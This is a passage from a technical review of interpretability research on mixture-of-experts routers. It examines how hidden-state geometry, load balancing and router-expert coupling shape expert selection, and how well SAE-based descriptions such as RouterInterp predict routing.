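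The paper tests this by comparing all pairs of tokens from 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. Tokens with close hidden states had close scores in every model. Tokens with distant hidden states sometimes had distant scores and sometimes close ones, because a few dozen scores cannot preserve all the information in a hidden state of a few thousand numbers. In the example, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) are far apart but get identical scores. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the proof and measurements support only sufficiency.

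Even "sufficient" needs a qualification, because a small change in the scores can alter the expert set when two experts are nearly tied, as B and C are. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, give a condition that rules this out. The expert set stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. That gap is 0.02 in the example, so only changes below 0.01 are certain to leave the set unchanged.

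A measurement by Wang and colleagues suggests that the choice between experts is often close. They kept only the 1,200 largest of 2,048 directions in the hidden states and recomputed the routing. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed on more than 40% of tokens. Small details of the hidden state can therefore decide which of the experts near the cut-off run, even if they barely affect the scores overall.

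The bound holds for any matrix, including one filled with random numbers, so it does not explain what a trained router has learned. Some evidence indicates that training tunes the router to ordinary text. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens of a text, the router's highest probability fell, which suggests that the scrambled text produced hidden states less aligned with the router's rows.

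Wang and colleagues took 100 web texts and 100 mathematical texts and averaged the hidden states within each text. Texts with similar averages used similar experts, and two texts of the same kind tended to have more similar averages than a web text and a mathematical text. An expert can therefore look like a mathematics specialist just because mathematical text produces a different kind of hidden state, even if nothing in the router represents mathematics as a category.

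### Directions that all tokens share

The second proposition by Wang and colleagues is about load balancing. Suppose each token's hidden state is $h_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is a component that all tokens share and the individual parts $\xi_t$ average to zero. When scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear. Averaged over all tokens, the probability of expert $i$, whose router row is $r_i$, is then approximately

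$$\bar{p}_i \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\left(r_i \cdot \mu - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j \cdot \mu\right)$$

The individual parts cancel out on average, leaving only the shared component, $\mu$. Even use requires every expert to have the same average probability, $1/N$, so $\mu$ must add the same amount to every expert's score. This doesn't change which experts score highest, so $\mu$ doesn't affect which are chosen.

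In the example, a large first number in every hidden state would send nearly every token to A, whose row starts with 1.5. A balancing penalty would push the first numbers of the four rows closer together. If all four became 0.35, their current average, the first number in $h$ would raise or lower all four scores equally and would not affect which expert is chosen.

This derivation assumes small scores and a router trained only for balance. Real routers also learn from the prediction loss, so Wang and colleagues expect them to reduce the shared direction's influence rather than remove it. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states within a text become more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs do not, and the router responds less to the shared direction. Two models trained without a balancing penalty, Moonlight and Trinity Mini, did not show this pattern. But their developers also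 used a different optimiser, and Trinity Mini's hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less of a shared direction to suppress.

If the proposition roughly holds, a router may not respond to some of the most prominent information in a hidden state because tokens across the training batch share it. Wang and colleagues suggest this could explain an earlier finding that models lose topic specialisation when developers enforce balance within small batches. A small batch may contain few topics, and what its tokens share changes from one batch to the next.

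### Three hard cases

Wang and colleagues describe three cases in which texts that seem similar to a person do not use similar experts, even though routing depends on the hidden state.

In one case, Wang and colleagues examined which experts three MoE models activated on solutions to 30 questions from the February 2025 round of HMMT, a mathematics competition. Sixty language models had written the solutions. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of the router's selections. The lists for two solutions to the same question by different models had a Jaccard overlap of about 60%. The overlap was about the same for solutions to different questions by the same model, and much higher for two solutions to the same question by the same model.

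The 60% overlap is hard to interpret by itself, because two random lists would also overlap by 60% if each contained three quarters of the experts. The comparison between conditions is more informative and suggests that the way a model writes affects expert use about as much as the question it answers does. This makes "the expert for this kind of problem" a doubtful label, although an expert could still have a describable role related to wording or notation.

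Wang and colleagues gave the model Ling-mini three pairs of requests. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, another asked about the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and the last asked for solutions to competition problems in different languages. Within each pair, the model used nearly the same experts while processing the prompts. During generation, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and expert use on the prompts did not predict which. Three pairs are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that routing measured on prompts may not carry over to answers. Many studies of expert specialisation measure routing only on existing text.

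In the last case, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts in its late layers for two unrelated prompts. One was a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and the other was a 2,500-token Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. Wang and colleagues then wrote a single paragraph, found the 12 of 32 experts the model used most for it in each late layer, and removed the other 20. Removing them in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts about four different topics by less than 10%. The loss rose substantially when the text also included an answer, so the removed experts mattered once the model had begun to respond.

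Wang and colleagues suspect this comes from the fixed format in which gpt-oss-20b begins its answers. Late layers prepare the next output, so if every answer starts with the same few tokens, the late hidden states may converge whatever the prompt is about. Consistent with this, the convergence weakened when they removed the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a conversation, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which does not write out its reasoning before answering, showed no comparable convergence.

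They conclude from these cases that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding the geometry of hidden states, which is an open problem even for dense models. They add that it may be harder, because different hidden states can lead to the same experts.

The cases are good evidence against predicting expert use from the topic of a text, but they don't establish this stronger conclusion. They compare expert use summed over whole texts, so the router could still follow a describable rule for each token. The explanation for gpt-oss-20b, that late routing follows the expected output, is the beginning of such a rule. A function of a complicated object can also be much simpler than the object. For example, if a router used only one coordinate of the hidden state, we could explain its choices without understanding the other 2,879.

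### The part of the hidden state that affects the choice

How much of the hidden state a router uses has an exact answer, which Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, obtain with a singular value decomposition. This standard operation writes the router matrix as

$$R = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the space of hidden states, all at right angles to one another, and the numbers in $\Sigma$ show how strongly the router responds to each. Keeping only the directions with a response above zero splits the hidden state into two parts:

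$$h_{\text{vis}} = V V^{\top} h, \qquad h_{\text{blind}} = h - h_{\text{vis}}, \qquad R\,h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The router-visible component $h_{\text{vis}}$ produces all the scores, and the router-blind component $h_{\text{blind}}$ contributes exactly nothing to them.

In the four-expert example, the third entry of every router row is zero, so the third coordinate is router-blind. Changing $h$ from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 5) doesn't change the scores, the expert set {A, B} or the routing weights of 0.75 and 0.25. But A and B receive the whole hidden state. If B has a neuron that responds to the third coordinate, that neuron now fires and B's output changes. Two tokens can therefore reach the same expert with the same weight and be processed differently, for a reason that doesn't appear in the routing record.

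The visible component has at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts, a small fraction of the hidden state's dimensions in all six models that Ye and colleagues studied.

| Model | Experts per layer | Size of hidden state | Largest possible visible share of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 2,048 | 6.3% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 62 | 1,536 | 4.0% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
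| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 4,096 | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 2,880 | 1.1% |

Even this slightly overstates what can affect the choice, because a direction that raises all scores equally counts as visible but never changes which experts are chosen. Labzin and colleagues therefore subtract the average row from every row of the router before the decomposition, which leaves at most one dimension fewer than there are experts. In four models, the reduced version reproduced every expert set exactly. For gpt-oss-20b, the same step would narrow the problem from 2,880 numbers to at most 31. Those numbers have no labels, and earlier layers have computed them from the whole text, so an explanation still has to describe them in words.

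### What probes find in each part

Ye and colleagues then trained probes on each component to predict the top-scoring expert at the same layer and the next. The approximate accuracies across their six models were as follows.

| Component given to the probe | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible | 99% | 35% |
| Router-blind | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% follows from the construction, because the visible component contains everything the router uses. A probe that learned the router's own matrix would be right every time. The result confirms that the calculation works but provides no new information about the model.

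The other three figures are empirical. The blind component cannot affect the choice at this layer, yet it predicts that choice 67% of the time. The two components must therefore be correlated, as they would be if both contained traces of the same word. Studies that predict routing from grammar or topic may likewise be relying on information that the router does not use.

Ye and colleagues take the figures for the next layer as evidence that experts turn the blind component into the next layer's routing signal. They say the visible component contains almost no information about the next choice. That is too strong, since the visible component's 35% accuracy is far above the 1 to 3% or so expected from guessing at random among 32 to 128 experts. The comparison also favours the blind component, which has at least 15 times as many dimensions and can predict more about the next layer simply because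 it contains more of the hidden state.

Labzin and colleagues controlled for size by comparing the visible component with an equally small summary of the whole hidden state, made from its directions of greatest variation. A linear rule for predicting each from one layer to the next explained 79 to 86% of the variation in the summary, but only 37 to 54% in the visible component. However, the summary recovered only 40 to 80% of the experts selected at its own layer, while the visible component recovered about 99% or more. Predictability across layers is therefore common in hidden states and does not single out the information that controls routing.

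Labzin and colleagues also qualify the claim by Ye and colleagues that the routing signal "rotates", so that each layer selects experts by new criteria. Each router has its own axes, so a signal can appear to change completely when only the axes have changed. They rotated the visible components of all layers to align them as closely as possible. A single linear rule for all layers then explained 39 to 71% of the variation in the next layer's component, compared with 3 to 22% before. Part of the apparent change at each layer is therefore a change of axes. The routers themselves are still specific to their layers, since averaging or sharing their weights badly damaged the models.

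Ye and colleagues probed both the visible and blind components for the language of the text, the identity of the token and its position. They found all three mostly in the blind component, especially in middle layers. The difference in size between the components also affects this comparison, but the result suggests that middle-layer routers make little use of some obvious surface properties. Ye and colleagues also argue that the path of experts across several layers has a clearer meaning than any one expert.

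Ye and colleagues also found that the router's weights tend to be largest on the coordinates where hidden states are largest, with a correlation of about 0.6. A probe that used only the top 2% of coordinates by size predicted the top expert with roughly 30 to 80% accuracy, while the same number of randomly chosen coordinates rarely gave better than 5%. The large coordinates clearly hold much of the information relevant to routing. The paper calls them "causally sufficient" for routing, but the probes cannot show this because nobody removed the other coordinates and ran the router again.

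### How router rows come to resemble their experts

The way routers learn offers a possible reason for this regularity and connects the router's choice with what happens inside the expert. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, call the connection geometric coupling. It involves the internal structure of an expert, which in most current models is

$$E_i(h) = W_i^{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_i^{\text{gate}} h) \odot W_i^{\text{up}} h\right)$$

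Each neuron in the expert has one row in the gate matrix and one in the up matrix. The neuron takes the dot product of $h$ with each row, applies SiLU to the gate result, and multiplies that by the up result (the $\odot$ sign) to get its activation. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. The down matrix turns the activations of all neurons into the expert's output.

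When a token with hidden state $h$ goes to expert $i$, the prediction loss $\ell$ has these gradients for the expert's router row $r_i$ and for the gate row $w_{i,k}$ of its neuron $k$:

$$\nabla_{r_i} \ell = \gamma_i\, h, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}} \ell = \delta_{i,k}\, h$$

The updates to an expert's router row and to its neurons' rows are multiples of the same vector, the token's hidden state $h$. If a token with $h = (2, 1, 0)$ goes to expert B, plain gradient descent adds one multiple of (2, 1, 0) to B's router row and other multiples to the rows of B's neurons. Expert C's router row and neurons get no update from the prediction loss on this token. Over billions of tokens, B's router row and neurons become different weighted sums of the same hidden states, those of the tokens B processed. Coordinates that are usually large in $h$ also get larger updates, which may be part of why routers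 put most weight on them.

The multiples $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ can differ in size and sign, so a shared history doesn't force the rows to point the same way. AdamW, the usual optimiser, also rescales each coordinate separately. Ahrac and colleagues therefore say that the shared history gives a reason to expect coupling but doesn't guarantee it, and they tested for coupling in trained models.

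In an experiment on OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, selected experts with higher router scores had larger gate and up values before the activation function. The experiment used the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. It compared values within each expert, so the result does not merely reflect some experts having larger weights than others.

The correlation between router scores and neurons' responses might arise because some hidden states are longer or more distinctive than others and raise both for every expert. Ahrac and colleagues tested this in a model with about one billion parameters that they trained themselves. They matched each router row with a random expert from the same layer, measured the correlation again and averaged over 20 shuffles. If this were the whole explanation, the shuffled pairs would correlate as well as the true ones. The true pairs had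 a higher correlation at every checkpoint after the start of training, so some of the correlation is specific to a router row and its own expert.

The coupling peaks early in training. In OLMoE, the correlation for gate values rose until step 20,000 and then declined, but it was still positive at the last checkpoint, after 1.22 million steps. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Sui and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between router rows and gate rows directly in seven small models. The average cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, reached 0.2 to 0.4 within a few hundred steps and then fell. In one layer it became negative in all seven models, so high scores there tended to push the expert's gates down. Router rows therefore tend to align with their experts early in training, but they do not stay aligned in every layer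 of a finished model. *Redesign Mixture-of-Experts Routers with Manifold Power Iteration* (2026) also found that standard training leaves router rows less aligned with their experts' main weight direction than the rows of a router designed for that alignment.

Ahrac and colleagues argue that the balancing penalty breaks the coupling because its gradient reaches every router row on every token. They trained two models from the same starting values, one with the penalty and one with a balancing method that sends no gradient to the router. The average cosine similarity between different experts' router rows was about 0.6 with the penalty and between 0.13 and 0.32 without it.

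This comparison has two weaknesses as evidence that the experts became harder to tell apart. First, the model with the balancing penalty, unlike the other model, also had a penalty on large router scores. This extra penalty pushes all the scores in the same direction and could itself make the rows more alike. Second, a component that all rows share raises their cosines without affecting the selection, as in Wang and colleagues' proposition about shared directions. Measuring the cosines after subtracting the average row would show whether the differences that decide the choice had shrunk too.

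In a further experiment, Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with a running average of the hidden states that each expert had received. The layer sent each token to the experts whose averages it most resembled, with a correction for balance. The model's training perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router with the same kind of balancing. So a router can do nearly as well by following a simple rule of sending each token to the experts that have processed similar tokens before. The result doesn't show that learned routers make the same choices, since the experts in this model developed along with the simpler rule. The rule also doesn't specify what the similar tokens have in common, which an expert label is supposed to describe.

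### Does a high score predict what the expert will do?

If the router row and the expert share a training history, we might learn something from the score about what the expert computes, as well as whether it is selected. Ahrac and colleagues ran every expert on the same tokens and compared the experts the router had selected with those it hadn't. The table shows the average response of selected experts minus that of unselected ones, in standard deviations.

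| Model | Gate values | Up values |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.47 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.01 | +0.28 |

Selected experts respond more strongly than unselected ones in OLMoE, but in the other two models this holds clearly for only one of the two matrices. The router's score therefore does not reliably predict which experts would respond most strongly to a token.

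Ahrac and colleagues tested whether experts in OLMoE use the direction that the router uses to select them. One layer at a time, they removed the component along each selected expert's own router row from that expert's input, keeping the expert set and the routing weights fixed. For comparison, they did the same with 32 other directions taken from the expert's weights. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median comparison did. In the remaining layer, removing it slightly improved the predictions. The router direction was the most damaging of the 33 to remove in only one layer.

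The result is causal evidence that experts process information along the direction that got them selected. It probably overstates how much that direction matters compared with others, because the router picks tokens with a large component along it, so removing that component takes away more of the hidden state than removing one along an arbitrary direction. A fairer comparison would remove the same amount each time.

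A strong response inside an expert does not always produce a large output. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-View Latent MoE*, ran all experts on each token in a 24-layer model. They compared the router's ranking of the experts with a ranking by the length of each expert's output vector, relative to that expert's average. The two rankings agreed only weakly, especially in middle and deep layers. Agreement could be better in an ordinary MoE layer, because this model compresses the hidden state before the experts receive it, so its routers and experts do not learn from exactly the same vectors.

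The coupling also does not extend to the content of the expert's output. The argument from shared gradients covers the gate and up matrices, which take in the hidden state, but not the down matrix, which determines the output. *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) reports supporting evidence from Qwen3-30B-A3B, where experts that often run together have slightly similar gate matrices, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.21, but essentially unrelated up and down matrices. A high score for B may thus indicate that the token resembles those B learned from, but not what B outputs.

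## Can the rule for choosing an expert be put into words?

The router chooses experts by comparing dot products, so describing its rule in words requires coordinates that have names. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can supply some. If an SAE rewrites a hidden state as a sum of feature directions $d_f$ with activations $z_f$, the score of expert $i$, whose router row is $r_i$, splits into one term per feature:

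$$s_i = r_i \cdot h \approx \sum_f z_f\,(r_i \cdot d_f)$$

A feature raises the score of every expert whose row has a positive dot product with the feature's direction. If the features have names, we can list the ones that push a token towards an expert. RouterInterp, the method of Lasy and colleagues, builds on this idea and uses a language model to turn the list into a paragraph. The required length of that paragraph depends on what experts specialise in.

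### One domain or many fragments

Lasy and colleagues call a fine-grained category of text, such as anatomy, diseases or procedures within medicine, a micro-domain. Text contains far more micro-domains than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, the micro-domains that share an expert are similar, and a short label such as "medicine" can cover them. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, they are mostly unrelated, and an accurate label has to be a list joined by "or". The hypotheses differ only when there are fewer experts than micro-domains. With enough experts, each micro-domain could have its own, which may be why some of Monet's 262,144 experts look coherent.

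The router's simplicity favours neither hypothesis. A router row close to the sum of the directions for "bruise" and "resistor" gives a high score to a token with either feature, so a single matrix can implement an "or".

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect superposed specialisation, one of which extends the theory of superposition from neurons to experts. Features interfere when they are active together, and in the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues a feature interferes only with others in the same expert. Bruises and resistors rarely occur together, so one expert can hold a separate response to each with little interference. Anatomy and diseases often occur together, so their responses would interfere more. Training should therefore favour a router that gives each expert unrelated micro-domains. But closely related micro-domains will also tend to reach the same experts, because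 an expert that has to combine anatomy with disease needs both, and because similar hidden states get similar scores. The argument does not establish which tendency is stronger.

Their other reason is load balancing. A document mostly stays on one topic, so if developers compute the balancing penalty over a few documents at a time, the router has to spread each topic over many experts to keep the penalty low. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demons in the Detail* by training MoE models with up to 43 billion parameters. Most open-source training frameworks compute the penalty within a micro-batch, the handful of sequences that one group of processors handles at a time. With that method, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. When Qiu and colleagues computed the penalty over the whole training batch, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics, and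 the models also predicted text better.

How mixed an expert is therefore depends partly on how the model was trained. OLMoE's training batches contain four million tokens, enough for plenty of variety, but the penalty may cover only a small part of a batch at a time. OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss.

The balancing argument also supports only part of the hypothesis. It counts against experts for topics, because long stretches of text share a topic. An expert for verbs or commas would receive its share of tokens from nearly every document, so the penalty would not discourage it.

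Evidence from broad categories of text fits this. Lasy and colleagues repeated Jiang and colleagues' Mixtral comparison on gpt-oss-20b, using about ten million tokens from 16 subsets of the Pile, a large text collection. For each expert and subset, they divided the subset's share of the expert's tokens by its share of the corpus. Most ratios were close to 1, but GitHub code or arXiv papers were strongly over-represented in a few experts' tokens. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites other work that found routing only weakly aligned with the domains people recognise. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that experts could still specialise in coherent domains that cut across the subsets.

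### Twenty features in eleven clusters

For a finer test, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 SAE features that best predicted each expert's selection. They generated a description of each feature from the passages that activated it most, turned the descriptions into vectors with a sentence-embedding model, and grouped the vectors into about 50 clusters. They then counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into. By their reading, the domain hypothesis predicts one cluster and the superposed hypothesis predicts close to 20. At the deepest layer they tested in each model, the average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

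Chance gives a more useful upper comparison than 20. If 20 features fall at random into $K$ clusters of equal size, the expected number of occupied clusters is

$$K\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^{20}\right)$$

which is 16.6 for $K = 50$. The observed averages lie about a third of the way from this value down to 1. An expert's features are thus more related than a random handful but much too varied to fit a single cluster. Lasy and colleagues count this as evidence for superposed specialisation while granting that experts keep some thematic coherence. The result fits an intermediate position better than either hypothesis in its pure form.

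The figures depend heavily on the number of clusters, $K$. The random value would be 8.8 with $K = 10$ and 19.6 with $K = 500$. With 500 clusters, an expert that specializes in medicine might occupy a dozen, because anatomy, diseases and drugs would each have their own. The domain hypothesis predicts a value of 1 only if the clusters are as broad as the domains.

Real clusters also differ in size, which lowers the number of clusters expected by chance. If ten of the 50 clusters held 70% of the features, 20 random features would fall in about 13 clusters, and an observed 11 would look close to random. Repeatedly drawing 20 features at random from the actual dictionary would give a better baseline. The count also doesn't show how the features are spread. Eleven clusters could mean ten features on one theme and ten others each on a separate theme, or about two features on each of eleven themes.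 In the first case, a one-line label with exceptions would be enough.

Lasy and colleagues also assign each feature to at most one expert, which can make an expert look more scattered than it is. Suppose experts A and B both run on chemistry, but most chemistry features have a slightly stronger link to A. Those features go to A, and B's list is filled with whatever is left. Experts must often share topics like this in gpt-oss-20b, which selects four experts for every token. The rule can also make experts look more focused than they are, because it keeps all-purpose features such as punctuation off most lists. The 20 features listed for an expert are therefore the ones that distinguish it from the others, and they may not be the ones that matter most to its selection.

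An expert could also perform a single operation and still have features scattered across topics. Closing a bracket is the same operation in LaTeX, C code and a legal citation, but descriptions of the three features would mention mathematics, programming and law. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar processing, though they suggest the second as a promising way to understand routing. Clustering descriptions of the input cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

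Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on experts' outputs might help put the rule into words. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained a separate SAE with 512 features for each of the 128 experts in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Together these SAEs explained 52% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 39% when the pairing of experts and SAEs was reshuffled for every sequence. Each expert's outputs therefore have a stable structure of their own, though part of that structure is unavoidable because an expert can write to at most a quarter of the output dimensions. Bistras and Johnson have not tested whether people can interpret the features.

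### From features to a paragraph

RouterInterp begins by finding the features that help an expert get selected. It measures how close an expert is to the cut-off with a routing margin,

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. In the four-expert example with top-2 routing, B scores 1.90 and the second-highest score among the others is C's 1.88, so B's margin is 0.02. Lasy and colleagues estimate how much a feature contributes to the margin by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the margin changes along its direction:

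$$c_{if} = z_f \; d_f \cdot \nabla_h m_i$$

If we treat the first number in $h = (2, 1, 0)$ as a feature with an activation of 2, the feature contributes 0.2 to B's margin, because B's row exceeds C's by 0.1 at that coordinate. By this estimate, removing the feature would lower the margin to −0.18, and B would no longer run. But removing it leaves $h = (0, 1, 0)$, for which C scores 1.08, B scores 0.90, and A and D score zero, so A drops out and B still runs. The estimate fails here because it assumes that C remains the expert B must outscore to run, a limitation that Lasy and colleagues note.

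They average each feature's positive contributions over the tokens the router sends to the expert, then subtract the average over the other tokens. For the written descriptions, they keep the 45 features with the largest differences for each expert, again assigning each feature to only one expert.

For each feature, RouterInterp then collects passages where the feature is active, including some where the router selects the expert and some where it selects different experts instead. The contrast helps because a feature for "diode", for example, may lead to this expert in a patent but not in a shop listing.

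Finally, a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the passages grouped by feature and writes one description, merging groups that show the same pattern. Lasy and colleagues print the result for Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, which they picked at random. According to the description, the expert is active in the following contexts:

- words for injuries and medical conditions, especially "bruised" and fragments such as "blister" and "infarct";
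- technical and structured writing, including code, mathematics, legal citations and medical terminology;
- the last pieces of brand names, company names and technical terms;
- "diode", "resistor" and "rectifier" in patents, diagrams and specifications.

Another expert's description combines C and C++ preprocessor directives with spices and herbs. These descriptions match what the superposed hypothesis predicts, but they are not independent evidence for it, because the method gives the language model 45 separate groups of passages with instructions to keep distinct patterns apart.

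The items about injuries and electronic components are specific enough to check. The item about technical writing would fit a large part of the Pile, so it can produce many correct guesses and many false ones. The prompt also instructs the language model not to write in the form "X but not Y", so the description omits the conditions under which another expert outscores Expert 2, even though the contrasting passages contain information about them.

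### How well the paragraphs predict routing

To score a description, Lasy and colleagues gave it to another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, along with 100 new passages per expert. Fifteen contained tokens that the router had sent to the expert, and these tokens were highlighted. The other 85 contained none, and their highlights were random. Luna rated how well the highlighted tokens matched the description on a scale from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 or more counted as a prediction that the expert was active.

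The table gives average F1 scores over the layers tested.

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label made with the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp description | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The gain over token lists on gpt-oss-20b is about 65%. These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. Abstracts that Lasy and colleagues submitted to two conferences earlier that year give gains of 77% and 57%.

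In one of the two RouterInterp variants for gpt-oss-20b, average precision was 0.47 and average recall was 0.64. With 15 positive and 85 negative passages, that means catching about ten of the positives and wrongly flagging about 11 of the negatives. A flagged passage is about three times as likely to involve the expert as a randomly chosen one, but slightly more likely to be a false alarm than a hit.

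Grouping the evidence by feature seems to help. When the language model instead described an expert from complete passages, without SAE features, recall rose to 0.81 but precision fell to 0.30 because the descriptions were too broad. Descriptions based on frequent token pairs had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.59. RouterInterp had better precision than both, and better recall than the token-pair descriptions. It needs longer descriptions to achieve this, and going from 25 to 45 features per expert added about 90 tokens to the description but only about 0.03 to the score.

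Whole passages are also an easier test than single tokens. An average expert in gpt-oss-20b runs on one token in eight. If its selections were independent, it would be absent from only 1.4% of 32-token passages. Passages that never use the expert are therefore likely to be unusual, and a description may succeed by recognising their general character. It would be harder to tell which of two neighbouring tokens in a sentence goes to the expert.

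Lasy and colleagues compared Luna's judgements with people's on 150 examples from 25 experts. Two human raters agreed 81% of the time, and Luna and a human rater agreed 86% of the time. So Luna is a reasonable stand-in for a human reader, but people often disagree about whether a passage fits one of these descriptions.

### Features predict routing better than prose does

Lasy and colleagues also tested how well SAE features predict routing without using the written descriptions. For each expert, they trained a logistic regression to predict from the features active on a token whether the router would select that expert. The macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over experts, was 0.73 at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 at layer 11 of OLMoE. Each regression has a separate weight for each of up to 131,072 features, so it is no easier to read than the router.

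The gap between 0.73 and 0.49 suggests that much of the information is lost when the rule is written as a paragraph. A description covers at most 45 features and leaves out their weights and the competition from other experts. The gap only roughly measures the loss, because one test is about tokens and the other about passages. The two scores also vary differently from layer to layer. The table gives both scores for gpt-oss-20b, along with the share of variance in the hidden states that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

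| Layer | Variance the SAE misses | F1 from features | F1 from description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Prediction from features is best at layer 20, where the descriptions score worst, and worst at layer 16, where they score second best. Lasy and colleagues suggest that writing and scoring descriptions can mask the effect of a poor SAE. This is plausible, since the language model reads actual passages and may notice patterns that the features capture badly. But it also means a good description score is weak evidence that the SAE found the right features.

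Lasy and colleagues argue that better sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would improve RouterInterp. At layer 16, switching to an SAE that left 0.19 of the variance unexplained, instead of 0.23, raised the score for prediction from features from 0.30 to 0.44, but the description score barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.52. Across layers, SAE accuracy is only loosely related to how well the features predict. Layer 4 has the most accurate SAE but the second-worst score for prediction from features.

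They also found that prediction improved as they kept more of each token's active features. At layer 20, macro-F1 rose from 0.28 with one feature to 0.79 with 128. They take this to mean that experts are polysemantic. But prediction would also improve if every expert had a single coherent domain, because an expert's score is a sum over everything in the hidden state, and including more of the terms brings the prediction closer to the total.

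### Why similar labels score 0.8 in one test and 0.3 in another

Most of Herbst and colleagues' labels had F1 scores above 0.8 in their own test. Labels that Lasy and colleagues made with the same method averaged 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. The tests differ in the balance of positive and negative cases, the choice of passages and the strictness of the judge.

Always answering "active" has a recall of 1 on both tests. Its precision is 0.5 on the ten positive and ten negative passages that Herbst and colleagues used, and 0.15 with 15 positive passages in 100. The F1 scores are

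$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2 \times 0.15 \times 1}{0.15 + 1} \approx 0.26$$

The change in balance also lowers the scores of good labels. In the earlier F1 example, the label's score fell from 0.80 to about 0.55, which is more than half of the drop from 0.8 to 0.38.

The choice of passages probably accounts for much of the rest. Herbst and colleagues took their positive passages from the few on which an expert makes its largest updates, whereas Lasy and colleagues counted a passage as positive if any of its tokens was sent to the expert. A label that covers only an expert's strongest use isn't penalized in the first test, because the expert's other uses never come up, but it misses most of the positive passages in the second. Lasy and colleagues report that 19% of the labels for OLMoE scored zero because they were too narrow.

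Testing on the strongest examples can also fail to detect that a label is too broad. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) doubled the number of inputs each neuron label covered by adding random ones, then checked whether the label's score fell. On evenly sampled inputs, the correlation between label and neuron fell in nearly every case. When half of the inputs were among those that activated the neuron most, it fell in only 60% of cases. F1 passed this check on the full set of inputs, so the sampling is a bigger concern than the measure.

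The judges also had different instructions. Herbst and colleagues allowed a rough fit, while Lasy and colleagues asked for a match between the highlighted token, its context and a specific pattern in the description. The second test is less strict than its prompt suggests, because the passing grade of 2 means a match that is "plausible but ambiguous or incomplete".

The lower scores are the relevant test of whether the router's rule can be put into words, because the router selects an expert for its minor uses as well as its major ones. Herbst and colleagues focused instead on the cases in which an expert changes the hidden state most. Both sets of results would be right if an expert has one strong function that can be described in a sentence and many weak ones that can't, which may be the case. This could be tested by scoring both kinds of description on the same passages, giving more weight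 to those on which the expert makes a large update.

### Explaining one learned component through another

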